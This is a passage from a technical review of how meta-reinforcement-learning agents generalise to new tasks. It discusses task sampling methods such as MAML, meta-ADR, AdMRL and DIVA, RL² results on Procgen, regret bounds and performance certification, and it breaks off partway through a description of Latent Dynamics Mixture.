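Averaged over seeds, only the agents trained on the standard range performed reasonably well across the grid. Those trained on the widest range did badly even though every test goal lay inside it. Mehta and colleagues conclude that MAML is extremely sensitive to the task distribution. They say that an agent trained on a narrow range adapts poorly to goals just outside it, while one trained on a wide range is unable to specialise, a problem they call meta-underfitting.

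### Unstable training or overfitting

The failures with wide ranges look more like unstable optimisation than memorisation. For an agent trained on goals from −2 to 2, the test contains no unfamiliar goals, so a gap between training tasks and new ones can't explain its poor average. Memorisation should also become less likely as the range widens. A policy that ignores its rewards does best by staying near the origin, where the average distance to the goal is about 0.38 in the standard range and 1.53 in the widest, so the penalty for ignoring the context is about four times as large in the widest range. Training also draws fresh goals from a continuous range, so there is no short list of answers to store.

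Results from individual seeds support the same conclusion. Outside the standard range, results varied greatly between seeds, and several agents favoured the top left of the grid. The training goals were spread evenly around the origin, so the task distribution does not explain this preference.

Five seeds per range is also a small sample. If the standard and widest ranges were equally hard to train on, and six of the ten runs converged, a split at least as uneven as five against one would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For the split of five against three between the standard and narrowest ranges, the figure is 44%. The convergence counts are therefore fair evidence that the widest range is harder to train on than the standard one, but almost no evidence that the narrowest is.

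Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022), in *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, ran the same program but could not reproduce the large bias, finding only a slight one with the best score a little off centre. On test goals up to 3 from the origin in each coordinate, MAML's average return rose as the training range widened, from −204 with a limit of 0.5 to −173 with 1 and −150 with 2. The paper gives the training length for these averages as both 200 and 1,000 epochs, so longer training may explain part of the disagreement.

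A point that never moved would average about −230 on those goals over 100 steps, and one that headed straight for the goal at full speed would average about −25. The agent trained on the standard range closed roughly an eighth of that gap, and the one trained on the widest range closed about two-fifths. These results are better evidence of meta-overfitting than the convergence counts, because the agent trains reliably on the standard range but the adaptation it learns there transfers poorly to distant goals. A newer navigation experiment in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) gave a similar result. Uniform coverage of the goals consistently beat partial or biased coverage, and when the training goals did not cover the test goals, the policy fitted the training range and failed outside it.

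### When the gradient step makes the agent worse

Mehta and colleagues' own evidence for meta-overfitting comes from a different problem. It relies on negative adaptation, Deleu and Bengio's term for a gradient step that lowers the agent's return. MAML allows this because its objective includes only the return after the step, averaged over tasks. A task on which the agent's return falls from 10 to 8 therefore contributes as much to the objective as one on which it rises from 2 to 8.

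Deleu and Bengio studied two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that had to run at a target velocity. The gradient step usually helped, by about the same amount inside and outside the training range. It hurt performance at velocities of 0.6 to 1.1 for the half-cheetah and 0.6 to 1.6 for the ant, roughly where the unadapted policy already did best. They suspect that the starting weights had overspecialised on those tasks. Noise may also contribute, because the true gradient is close to zero where a policy is already near its best, and a step estimated from about 20 episodes may then be mostly noise. Deleu and Bengio also tried adding a constraint that the step should improve the return with high probability on most tasks, but in early experiments this did not significantly reduce the problem.

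Mehta and colleagues looked for negative adaptation in a simulated humanoid that has to run in a given direction. They compared the return after the gradient step with the change that the step had caused. They found the uneven adaptation mentioned earlier, in which weak policies stagnate or get worse. They interpret this as overfitting to some tasks at the expense of others that training had neglected. Deleu and Bengio found nearly the reverse pattern, in which adaptation hurt performance on the tasks the agent was best at.

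That interpretation has two problems. The return after the step equals the return before it plus the change, so the two would correlate even if the change were pure noise. The comparison also doesn't separate training directions from new ones, as a test for meta-overfitting must. Mehta and colleagues' returns for individual directions allow a rough check. Agents trained on directions from 0 to 60 degrees averaged returns of 83 at 30 degrees and 96 at 60 degrees. Agents trained only on 300 to 360 degrees averaged 95 and 105 on the same tests. The spreads on these four averages ranged from 32 to 51. Training on a direction therefore brought no visible advantage. The humanoid result shows that adaptation was uneven, but not that it failed because the tasks were new.

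### Proposing tasks with a discriminator

Mehta and colleagues' remedy, meta-ADR (meta Active Domain Randomization), replaces uniform sampling with a learned choice of training tasks. One round works as follows:

1. A set of small policies, called particles, propose tasks within the range that the designer has set. In the navigation problem, a task is a goal position.
2. MAML runs as usual on each proposed task, which yields episodes from before and after the gradient step.
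3. A second network, the discriminator, receives an episode and estimates the probability that it came from after the step.
4. The particle that proposed the task earns a reward equal to the logarithm of this probability, computed on the episodes from after the step.
5. The particles are trained to earn more of this reward, with an extra term that pushes them apart so that they keep proposing different tasks. The discriminator trains on the same episodes.

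MAML needs all these episodes anyway, so the method requires no extra interaction with the environment.

If the agent behaves the same before and after the gradient step, the discriminator can do no better than assign a probability of one half, and the reward is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$. If the two behaviours are easy to tell apart, the reward is close to its maximum of zero. Meta-ADR therefore favours tasks on which the step visibly changes the agent's behaviour. Mehta and colleagues call the reward a proxy for difficulty, but it doesn't depend on whether the change helps or harms. If the agent solves a task from its starting weights and the step changes nothing, that task earns the lowest reward, so the particles learn to propose it less often. The design gives no reason to expect that Meta-ADR would cure memorisation.

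The results fit this account. In the point navigation problem, where training was unstable, agents trained with meta-ADR did much better inside the training range and better outside it, and the large differences between seeds disappeared. When an ant had to walk to the goal, uniform sampling was already stable and meta-ADR made no visible difference. Mehta and colleagues think the extra terms in the ant's reward, such as a penalty for effort and a bonus for survival, may have smoothed training. On Ant-Velocity, with target speeds from 0 to 3, the gain was insignificant, and Matsumoto and colleagues read the published curves as showing that meta-ADR did worse than plain MAML at high speeds. With speeds up to 5, meta-ADR was slightly more stable. On the humanoid, meta-ADR made returns more consistent but did not stop weak policies from getting worse after the gradient step.

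### Other ways to choose the training tasks

Ant-Velocity is hard for uniform sampling because its tasks vary widely in difficulty. At a target speed of zero the ant only has to stand still, and Mehta and colleagues found that performance improved steadily during training only at speeds near zero. The ant even scored better at some near-zero speeds outside the training range than at faster speeds inside it. A curriculum could correct this imbalance, provided it can identify the tasks that need more practice.

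Matsumoto and colleagues' method, RMRL-GTS, draws tasks only from an easy and a middle region for the first half of training, then extends these regions in ten stages until they cover the whole range. Within the permitted region, it mostly gives a higher probability to tasks on which the agent scores poorly. After 1,000 epochs on Ant-Velocity, its average return over the training speeds was 44.1, against 44.5 for MAML, but its variance across speeds was 354, against MAML's 1,169. Over speeds from 0 to 5, which include faster ones than in training, its average was −15.3, against −33.8 for MAML. The method did worse than MAML on easy tasks (its best score was 72, against 87) but better on hard ones. Both parts of the method were necessary, since restricting the region alone gave results like MAML's, and favouring low-scoring tasks over the whole range from the start did worse than the combination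 at most speeds.

A low score is an imperfect guide, since some tasks have a low best possible return. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for the task with the largest gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Their method, AdMRL, learns a model of the environment's dynamics with weights $\phi$, which all tasks share, and describes each task's reward by parameters $\psi$:

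$$\min_\phi\,\max_\psi\Big[\max_\theta \eta(\theta,\psi)-\eta(\hat\theta_{\phi,\psi},\psi)\Big].$$

Here $\eta(\theta,\psi)$ is the real return of policy $\theta$ on task $\psi$, and $\hat\theta_{\phi,\psi}$ is the policy that would be best if the learned model were correct. The algorithm first finds that policy inside the model. It then collects real experience to improve the model and obtain a nearly optimal policy. Finally, it estimates how the gap in return between the two policies depends on $\psi$ and moves $\psi$ in the direction that widens the gap. The next round trains on this harder task.

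AdMRL outperformed MAML and PEARL with only 10 or 20 training tasks, while they used 150. It also used fewer than a million samples, compared with 80 million for MAML and 2.5 million for PEARL. But the comparison is uneven because AdMRL receives the reward function of each test task and can plan with it, so it never has to discover a hidden goal. Comparing AdMRL with the same model-based method trained on random tasks is a fairer test of task selection. Lin and colleagues found that uniform and Gaussian sampling both overfitted to the centre of the task range, while adversarial selection left smaller performance gaps at the edges. Adversarial selection also did better when they trained an ant on target velocities up to 3 in each direction and tested it on velocities up to 5.

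Predictive task sampling estimates the difficulty of candidate tasks from the training history, which avoids the heavy computation of trying out each one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, train a small network on pairs of task parameters and the agent's losses after adapting to those tasks. The network predicts a mean loss $m$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each new candidate, and training uses the candidates with the highest $\gamma_0 m+\gamma_1\sigma$, where the constants $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ weight the two terms. With MAML, this improved the return on the hardest tenth of tasks by over 20% on every meta-RL benchmark they tried, although average return did not always improve. The candidate pool also has to stay moderate in size. In a sine-wave regression test, choosing from eight times as many tasks as training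 used made results worse, probably because the selected tasks were concentrated in one small region.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, address a delay in this scheme. The network learns how difficult each task was for the current policy, but the selected tasks will train the next policy, for which the difficulty ranking may differ. Their predictor learns from past rounds to forecast the next round's losses. On a two-legged walker with varying target speeds, the return on the hardest tenth of tasks was −1.5, compared with −27.9 for the earlier predictor and −34.2 for uniform sampling. It took about 8% more running time than uniform sampling. On a reaching problem it scored −27.8, slightly behind the −26.5 of a method that runs the extra candidates. The test tasks came from the same range as the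 training tasks, so these gains show better coverage of hard tasks within that range and don't show adaptation beyond it.

All these methods assume that varying the task parameters produces usefully different tasks. Costales and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, consider simulators where it rarely does. Their version of grid navigation sets the goal's vertical position by adding 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and rescaling the sum. The sum can range from −24 to 24, but its standard deviation is only 4, so random settings nearly always put the goal near the middle. Their method, DIVA, keeps an archive with one cell for each combination of values of the features the designer cares about, here the goal's two coordinates. It repeatedly alters stored settings and files the results by their features, which gradually fills the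 empty cells. A VariBAD agent then trains on tasks from the archive.

DIVA clearly beat two methods that choose tasks by the agent's performance, even though they used three times as many environment steps. It also did better on a simulated chemistry game and a racing game. Costales and Nikolaidis built the awkward parameters themselves, so the size of DIVA's advantage partly reflects how awkward they made them.

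| Method | Access to the task parameters |
|---|---|
| Meta-ADR | Can set them within a given range |
| RMRL-GTS | Can set them, and can order them by difficulty |
| AdMRL | Can set them, and knows a reward formula that is differentiable in them; also receives the reward function at meta-test |
| Predictive task sampling | Has a numerical description of each candidate task before running it |
| DIVA | Can set the simulator's parameters and measure chosen features of the result; also has sample feature values from the target tasks |

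A designer without a useful numerical description of the tasks can still filter them by running agents on them. Hoppmann and Scholz describe two such filters used to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The first runs both the agent and a control policy for ten episodes on each candidate task. It keeps the task if the agent's score is neither too high nor too low and the control policy does badly, which rules out tasks where decisions hardly matter. The second, prioritised level replay, stores the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, and regularly trains the agent on them again. Both improved generalisation and sample efficiency over uniform sampling.

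## Recurrent agents trained on a limited number of game levels

The navigation experiments drew new training goals from a continuous range, so they never ran out of tasks. Many developers have only a fixed set of tasks, so the number of tasks matters as well as their range. In *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2020) measured how the number of training tasks affects RL², the method that adapts through a recurrent network's memory. They used Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates each level from a number. Each level is a task, and experimenters can generate as many as they need, train on some and test on others.

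### Two games and up to 100,000 levels

In ModifiedCoinrun, the agent starts in the middle of a platform level and has to find a coin at the far left or far right. Alver and Precup changed the game because the agent in the original Coinrun starts at the far left and doesn't need to explore. In Heist, the agent collects coloured keys, unlocks the matching doors and reaches a gem. Reaching the coin or gem earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The agent sees only a small patch of the level around it, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps. In ModifiedCoinrun, touching an enemy, a saw or lava also ends it.

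Each trial consisted of two episodes on the same level, because longer trials did not change final performance. An agent that adapts should explore in the first episode until it finds the target, then go straight to it in the second. Agents trained on 100,000 levels did this on levels they had never seen. The behaviour did not appear in agents trained on too few levels.

Alver and Precup then varied the training set from 10 levels to 100,000, with three runs for each size. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took about 10,000 levels. The gap was still large at the sizes Procgen's designers recommend (200 levels in easy mode and 500 in regular mode). It appeared even in the easy modes, where the colours stay fixed and only the layout changes.

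*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents trained without meta-learning also needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, return on the training levels rose as the training set grew past a certain size. The paper attributes this to the mixture of levels acting as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

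A large training set was not always enough if its levels were all of one difficulty. Alver and Precup trained agents on 100,000 easy, mixed or hard levels and tested them on mixed ones. Agents trained only on hard levels sometimes failed to learn at all. Easy levels alone were enough in Heist, but agents in ModifiedCoinrun needed mixed levels. Alver and Precup attribute this difference to the risk of exploring. A Heist agent can explore safely throughout the first episode, but a ModifiedCoinrun agent may die before it has learned anything useful for the second.

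These results come from one algorithm, RL², and two games, so the figure of 10,000 levels may not hold for other algorithms or games. Alver and Precup tried other meta-RL methods, but these performed poorly, ran too slowly or needed too much memory. They left out MAML because of the computation it requires.

### What the scores can and cannot separate

Alver and Precup plot the score in the last episode of each trial, and the target is worth 10 points however long the agent takes to reach it. An agent that forgets the first episode but searches the level thoroughly again can therefore score as well as one that remembers. Training rewards speed, because the discount factor is 0.99. A coin reached after 100 steps contributes $10\times0.99^{100}\approx3.7$ to the discounted return, and one reached after 300 steps only about 0.5. But the gap in final scores mostly measures whether agents can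 finish unfamiliar levels, and the evidence that they use their memory comes from watching them play.

A small gap can also reflect poor performance on the training levels, which is the only reason the gap was smaller in Heist than in ModifiedCoinrun. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing scores on both training and new levels with those of an agent that acts at random. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). After 8 million steps, they averaged 2.88 on new Heist levels, while random play averaged 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on training levels to 6.94, well above random play, but did not improve the score on new ones, so the gap widened entirely because the agents played familiar levels better. Keshari's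 agents did not use meta-learning and played a different version of Heist, but the same check would help with any meta-RL result.

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² on Coinrun with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Its performance did not improve as it played 20 new levels. Agents that trained on many levels with ordinary PPO and were then fine-tuned on each new level did best with every number of training levels. This is weak evidence against RL², because finding the coin in ordinary Coinrun takes no exploration, so there is little worth remembering from one episode to the next. The fine-tuned agents also had 2 million steps on each new level, far more than the two episodes that Alver and Precup allowed.

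Adding tasks doesn't always help, and another experiment by Mandi and colleagues suggests why. They trained PEARL, which infers a task vector from experience, on ten tasks for a robot arm with a camera, and it failed to adapt to an eleventh. They suspect that the training tasks looked so different from one another that the agent never had to learn a useful task vector. If so, it still wouldn't have to learn one if it were given ten more tasks that are just as easy to tell apart by sight. Extra Coinrun levels make memorising harder, but extra tasks with an obvious cue may only give the agent more to memorise.

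More recent work still finds that a wider set of tasks helps. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more diverse training environments improved test performance on Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method it compared. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies improved more on unseen tasks as the number and diversity of training tasks grew. The gains were larger when a learned estimate of each action's value guided the policy than when the policy copied its own successful attempts. Those policies stay fixed at test time, so the result concerns transfer, not adaptation.

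### Why the best policy for a sample can be a poor one

Training on tasks sampled from the true task distribution can still produce a poor policy. The Bayesian argument for meta-RL implies that the policy with the best average return on $N$ sampled tasks acts as if all unsampled tasks were impossible.

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) gives an example that is easy to quantify. Each slot machine has two arms, and each arm pays a fixed amount. The two amounts are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent trains on a large but finite set of machines and gets ten pulls on each.

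No two training machines pay the same amount on the first arm, so one pull identifies the machine. The best policy for the sample uses task identification. It pulls the first arm, recalls which machine pays that amount, and uses that machine's better arm for the other nine pulls. The larger of two uniform numbers averages 2/3, so this policy earns $0.5+9\times\tfrac23=6.5$ on average.

On a new machine, the first payment matches nothing in the training set, and the training objective does not constrain what the policy does next. The policy could, for example, try the other arm and then settle on the worse one, which earns $0.5+0.5+8\times\tfrac13\approx3.67$, compared with 5 for random pulls.

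An agent with the true distribution as its prior keeps pulling the first arm if its first reward is above 0.75. Otherwise it tries the other arm and then uses the better one. After a first reward of $r$, staying yields $9r$, while trying the other arm yields $0.5+8\left(r+\tfrac{(1-r)^2}{2}\right)$ on average, and the two are equal at the threshold $r=0.75$.

| Policy | Average on training machines | Average on new machines |
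|---|---|---|
| Looks up the first payment, behaves badly if it is unfamiliar | 6.5 | 3.67 |
| Always tries both arms, then uses the better one | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Optimal for the true distribution | 6.41 | 6.41 |

Training favours the lookup policy by a small margin, as it favoured the colour reader in the box example, and a larger finite sample does not remove the problem. In practice, behaviour this bad is unlikely because a neural network usually responds in similar ways to similar payments. That protection comes from the network and its training, not from the objective.

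Tamar and colleagues also prove that the number of tasks needed can grow exponentially with the length of a trial, even when the agent can have only finitely many different experiences. In their construction, each task has its own $T$-digit binary number. The agent's states reveal the digits in order, with a small chance of error at each step, and the agent then chooses between two actions. The correct action depends on all $T$ digits and follows no pattern.

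With $T=20$ there are about a million tasks. A million random draws miss about 37% of them, because some tasks come up more than once. When the agent meets a task outside its sample, it has to interpret the digits as a misreading of some number in the sample, and it takes the action that suits that number. No learning method could do better, since the sampled tasks contain no information about the right action for the others. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about how tasks resemble one another.

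### Regularising the policy

Tamar and colleagues change the training objective so that it penalises policies that commit strongly to one action. In their setting, the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and the objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J_i(\pi)+\lambda\,\Omega_i(\pi)\big],\qquad \Omega_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_i\sum_t\|\pi(\cdot|h_t)\|_2.$$

Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost in training task $i$, $\Omega_i(\pi)$ is the penalty, $h_t$ is the agent's experience up to time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the policy gives every action the same probability.

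The guarantee depends on algorithmic stability, which means that leaving out one training task barely changes the performance of the policy the algorithm produces. An algorithm whose policy stores a separate answer for each task can be unstable, because leaving out a task also removes its answer.

To show that the penalty produces stability, Tamar and colleagues bound the distance $d$ between the best policy for all $N$ tasks and the best policy when one task is removed. The penalty makes the full objective curve upwards around its minimum, so the policy trained without the removed task must score worse on the full objective by at least a multiple of $\lambda d^2$. That policy is already optimal for the other $N-1$ tasks, so it can lose only on the removed one. Because that task has weight $1/N$, the loss is at most a multiple of $d/N$. Together, these bounds imply that $d$ is at most a multiple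 of $1/(\lambda N)$. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the objective curves upwards, because the cost in reinforcement learning is not a convex function of the policy.

A standard theorem turns stability into a bound on regret, the extra cost on new tasks compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\lambda T+2s\,(1+2Nu)+3u\,T\,C_{\max},\qquad s=\frac{2|\mathcal A|\,(D\,T\,C_{\max})^2}{\lambda N}.$$

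Here $s$ limits how much leaving out one task can change the policy's cost, and $u=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ accounts for the chance that the sampled tasks are unrepresentative. $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The first term arises because the penalty makes the policy more random than it should be. If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, the whole bound shrinks at that rate, so halving it requires 16 times as many tasks.

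The main assumption concerns $D$, which limits how much more likely any experience can be in one task than in another under the same policy. If a new task can lead to experiences that were impossible in training, as with the slot machines, $D$ is infinite and the bound does not apply. The slot machines' payments also vary continuously, while the theory assumes a finite set of possible costs. Adding noise to every transition makes $D$ finite but not small. With ten states, two possible costs and a 10% chance of a random transition, Tamar and colleagues' estimate for $D$ over ten steps is about $10^{22}$, and the bound contains $D^2$.

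They avoid $D$ when the true distribution contains only finitely many tasks. The bound then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ with a suitable $\lambda$, but it grows as the rarest task becomes less likely. The bound is still very loose. For example, with ten equally likely tasks, ten actions, ten steps and costs between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 10, yet at 95% confidence the bound falls below 10 only after about 6.5 million draws, even with the best $\lambda$. The chance that all ten tasks have appeared is already 95% after 50 draws.

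The proof therefore shows that regularisation can limit overfitting to tasks, but it does not give a usable estimate of how many tasks an agent needs. Alver and Precup's agents had an entropy bonus, a common regulariser that, like this penalty, discourages committing to one action. They still overfitted to small sets of levels, though the bonus was small.

### Estimating the distribution and training on the estimate

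Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, regularise the task distribution instead of the policy. They describe each task by $d$ numbers, written $\theta$, such as the coordinates of a goal. From $n$ training tasks they estimate how likely every other value of $\theta$ is, and then train the agent on draws from this estimate. The estimator places a small Gaussian hill on each training task and averages the hills:

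$$\hat f(\theta)=\frac{1}{n\,(h\sqrt{2\pi})^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of the hills. If it is too small, the estimate is little more than a list of the training tasks. If it is too large, the estimate blurs real differences in how likely the tasks are.

In the slot-machine example, suppose there are 100 training machines and $h=0.1$. A typical first payment is then within 0.1 of the first payments of about 20 training machines, so it no longer identifies a single machine. The agent has to allow for many possible payments from the second arm, so trying that arm becomes worthwhile.

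The regret bound starts from a simple observation. If the estimate is close to the true distribution, any policy has nearly the same average cost under both, so the best policy for the estimate must be nearly the best in reality. Precisely, the regret is at most $2C_{\max}T$ times the total difference between the two densities. A known result on the accuracy of the estimator then gives, with probability at least $1-1/n$,

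$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}.$$

Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the range of possible tasks, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on $d$ and on the density. The range must be bounded, and the density must not change too abruptly. The exponent $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the density is. A uniform distribution with sharp edges does not strictly meet these conditions, although designers of meta-RL benchmarks often use one.

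This bound grows only in proportion to the trial length $T$, and it allows continuous states, actions and costs. However, it weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With $\alpha=1$ and one dimension, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many. If every transition and cost probability can vary freely, even a problem with ten states, four actions and two possible costs has 480 dimensions, which makes the guarantee useless.

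Real sets of tasks often vary in only a few ways, so Rimon and colleagues extend the bound to tasks that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, which they find with principal component analysis. The exponent then depends on the dimension of this subspace, but the extension adds an error term that grows with $T^2$.

For a finite set of tasks, Rimon and colleagues use each task's frequency in the sample instead of Gaussian hills. In the ten-task example above, their bound then falls below the maximum regret after about 110 draws instead of 6.5 million. Training on these frequencies is the same as ordinary training on the sample, so when tasks are few enough to appear repeatedly, the better guarantee requires no regulariser. Regularisation matters when most new tasks will be ones the agent has never seen.

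Rimon and colleagues tested the idea by adding it to VariBAD, which maintains a belief about the current task. The agent had to find a goal hidden on a half-circle. Since VariBAD receives no description of the tasks, they used its learned task vectors in place of $\theta$ and placed the Gaussian hills on those. They then drew vectors from the estimate, used VariBAD's decoder to produce rewards and movements for them, and trained the policy on both these "dream environments" and the real tasks.

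With 20 or 30 training goals, the dream environments modestly raised VariBAD's average return on 50 new goals. That many goals cover the half-circle well enough to show its shape but leave gaps. With 10 training goals, VariBAD failed with or without the dream environments, and with 40 it was already close to optimal without them. The dream environments also helped more than mixing the learned vectors of different training tasks, perhaps because a point midway between two goals on a half-circle is not on the half-circle. The theory does not strictly cover this experiment, since the task vectors and the policy are both learned approximations.

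### When the new tasks come from another distribution

Both theories assume that new tasks come from the distribution that supplied the training tasks. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption. For rewards between 0 and 1, Liu bounds the average drop in return between training and test by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;\mathcal M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;\mathcal M_i|\theta)}{n}}\right].$$

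$D(P\|Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. The other terms measure how much information the meta-trained weights $\theta$ and the adapted weights $\phi_i$ hold about the training tasks $\mathcal M_i$. If that information stays limited, training on more tasks shrinks these terms but does not change the divergence.

In the box example, the training prizes are in boxes 1 to 4. If the test spreads them evenly over all ten boxes, $D(P\|Q)=\ln(10/4)\approx0.92$. The first term is then about $1.35/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the largest possible return, so the bound cannot rule out complete failure, however many trials the agent has had with the first four boxes. Liu also analyses agents that train broadly and then face a narrower set of tasks. For these agents, adding training tasks barely related to the target can weaken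 the guarantee.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment could in principle make up for a change of distribution. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines this using Banyan, a grid world in which the agent moves, combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal but not the recipe. The designer can vary the layout, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately. The agents in this study kept updating their weights, unlike an RL² agent at meta-test.

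After a single change of distribution, agents that had trained on more layouts, objects or recipe structures began the new tasks closer to the success rate they had reached on the old ones. Agents trained on more recipe structures also did better on the old tasks after learning the new ones.

The result was different when agents trained on ten distributions in a row, each combining $n$ layouts with $n$ recipe structures. With $n=16$, the success rate at the end of training on each distribution rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, it was 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. The success rate at the end of training on the tenth distribution fell steadily as $n$ rose from 16 to 256. Yet the agents with the most diverse training continued to improve on the first distribution without further training on it, from 0.77 to 0.93.

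Seth and colleagues infer that these agents kept improving at what all the tasks had in common but became worse at learning what was specific to each new set. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that the scores come from tasks on which the agent has just trained, and 256 combinations are easier to fit than 65,536. This can't explain the whole difference, because on the first distribution the agents with more combinations did better.

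Larger networks, a transformer and three continual-learning methods all failed to remove the effect. It also appeared in Kinetix, a physics-based control problem. Most of the experiments used only three random seeds, and Seth and colleagues did not test combinations of the remedies. Alver and Precup measured how well an agent with fixed weights handles new levels from the same generator, so these results do not contradict theirs. An agent can need thousands of tasks to handle new levels well and still be harder to specialise later.

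### Certifying an agent after training

A developer who cannot predict how many training tasks will be enough can still test the trained policy. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate a performance guarantee for a finished policy, whatever method trained it. The developer chooses a required level of performance $B$, such as a 90% success rate, draws $n$ new tasks from the distribution, and runs the policy many times on each. The guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the policy reaches $B$ on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all tasks in the distribution.

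The calculation has to allow for a limited number of tasks and a limited number of attempts at each. For every task, the developer computes a lower bound on the policy's true performance that is correct with probability $1-\beta$. Let $k$ be the number of tasks whose lower bound is below $B$. Then $\varepsilon$ solves

$$\Pr[Y\le n-K]=\Pr[X\ge K]-1+\frac{\delta}{n+1}.$$

$X$ is the number of correct bounds among the $n-k$ passing ones, if each is correct with probability $1-\beta$. $Y$ is the number of failures among $n$ sampled tasks, if a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks are failures. Both follow binomial distributions. The developer can try every $K$ and keep the smallest $\varepsilon$.

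For a grid world, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 attempts at each, $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. With these settings, even if the policy succeeds in all 1,000 attempts at a task, the lower bound on its success rate is $0.0001^{1/1000}\approx0.991$. If all 200 lower bounds are above 0.9, the equation gives $\varepsilon\approx0.07$. The developer can then be 99% confident that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time on at least 93% of tasks. If the developer knew the true success rates exactly and all 200 were above 0.9, the 93% would rise to about 97.7%.

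The calculation does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network. Schnitzer and colleagues also certified simulated walking robots and an agent that follows logical instructions. They compared the guarantees with success rates estimated from 10 million attempts in each environment. The guarantees held in every case and were usually close to the measured rates, especially where the policy was reliable.

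The sampled tasks must be independent of the training tasks, or an agent that had memorised its training tasks would pass. They must also come from the distribution the agent will face in use. Schnitzer and colleagues say the method applies to meta-RL, but the learned policies they tested receive a description of the task, so they don't have to infer it. For an RL² agent, each attempt would have to be a whole trial that starts with an empty memory.

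A certificate also doesn't show whether an agent is adapting or using a shortcut that works throughout the distribution. The agent that reads the wall colour would pass in any world where the colour still reveals the box, but its certificate would no longer apply once the colours changed.

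## Training on imaginary tasks to reach goals never seen in training

Developers often expect an agent to meet tasks from outside the training distribution but cannot build those tasks in advance. One response is to have the agent's own networks generate extra training tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) introduces Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), which does this by mixing the task vectors of real training tasks.

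### A grid with goals that training leaves out

Lee and Chung's main test uses a seven-by-seven grid with a hidden goal. During meta-training, the goal is in one of 18 cells, which form an inner and an outer group. At meta-test, it is in one of 27 other cells, roughly between the two groups. The reward is 1 for each step at the goal and -0.1 for every other step. A trial consists of four episodes of 30 steps, each starting from the same cell. One episode is too short to visit the whole grid but two are enough, so a good agent searches until it finds the goal and goes straight to it in later episodes.

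By the fourth episode, RL² and VariBAD both performed optimally on the training goals. VariBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL² did well on them early in meta-training, but its return then fell, which Lee and Chung attribute to overfitting. An early policy probably still wanders and sometimes reaches a test goal by chance. Further training would then remove detours through cells that never hold a training goal, since each step there reduces the return by 0.1. Validation tasks from the 18 training cells would not have revealed RL²'s decline, because its performance on those cells stayed high.

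### How LDM builds an imaginary task

LDM runs 16 copies of the agent, called workers, in parallel, and all of them train the same recurrent policy. Fourteen normal workers play real training tasks, and two mixture workers play imaginary ones. A trial works as follows:

1. For each normal worker, an encoder turns the experience so far into a task vector, as in VariBAD.
2. LDM adds up the 14 vectors, using random weights that it draws at the start of the trial.
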